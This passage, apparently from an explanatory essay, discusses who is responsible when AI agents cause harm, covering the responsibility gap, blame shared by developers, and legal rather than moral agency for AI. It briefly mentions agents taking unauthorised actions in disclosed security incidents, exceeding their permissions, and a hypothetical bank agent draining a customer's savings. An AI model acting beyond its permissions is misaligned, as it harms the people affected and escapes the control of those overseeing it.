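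Wrongly counting an agent as a moral agent could let people escape blame. Suppose a bank's agent drains a customer's savings. If the bank can blame the agent and say it has been retrained, the customer has nobody to hold to account. Developers can also argue that they couldn't have predicted what a system would do once it had learned for itself. Andreas Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, where a system does harm and neither it nor any person is to blame.

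The gap doesn't depend on treating AI systems as moral agents, though. Fourie points out that after the security incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nobody ascribed the unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. People can be to blame for a harm without having predicted exactly what it would be. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is to blame for the bite, even if she couldn't have said whom it would bite. A company that releases an agent after seeing it exceed its permissions is in a similar position.

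People and machines can also share responsibility without either having less of it. Two people who push a car off a cliff together are each fully to blame. So even if an agent qualified as a moral agent, its developers could be just as responsible as before. In practice, however, a company facing a lawsuit would have a strong incentive to argue that its agent's blame reduced its own.

Sparrow (2025) warns in *Making a Mimicry of Morality* that systems that merely seem to be moral agents would place substantial obligations on their developers and users. Sparrow would instead build AI as a tool and keep people responsible for high-stakes decisions in medicine and war. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that humans should be required to make certain decisions even if AI systems met all the standard criteria for moral agency, because systems without consciousness would differ from people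 in moral status and in what they can feel.

Fourie suggests separating legal agency from moral agency. He thinks it unlikely that any current AI meets the high bar for moral agency. But a corporation can own property and be sued without anyone first settling whether it is a moral agent, and some AI systems might have a similar legal status. This would help victims only if the system had money or insurance behind it. Otherwise, a company could shift its risks to an agent with no assets, and a customer who sued the agent and won would collect nothing.
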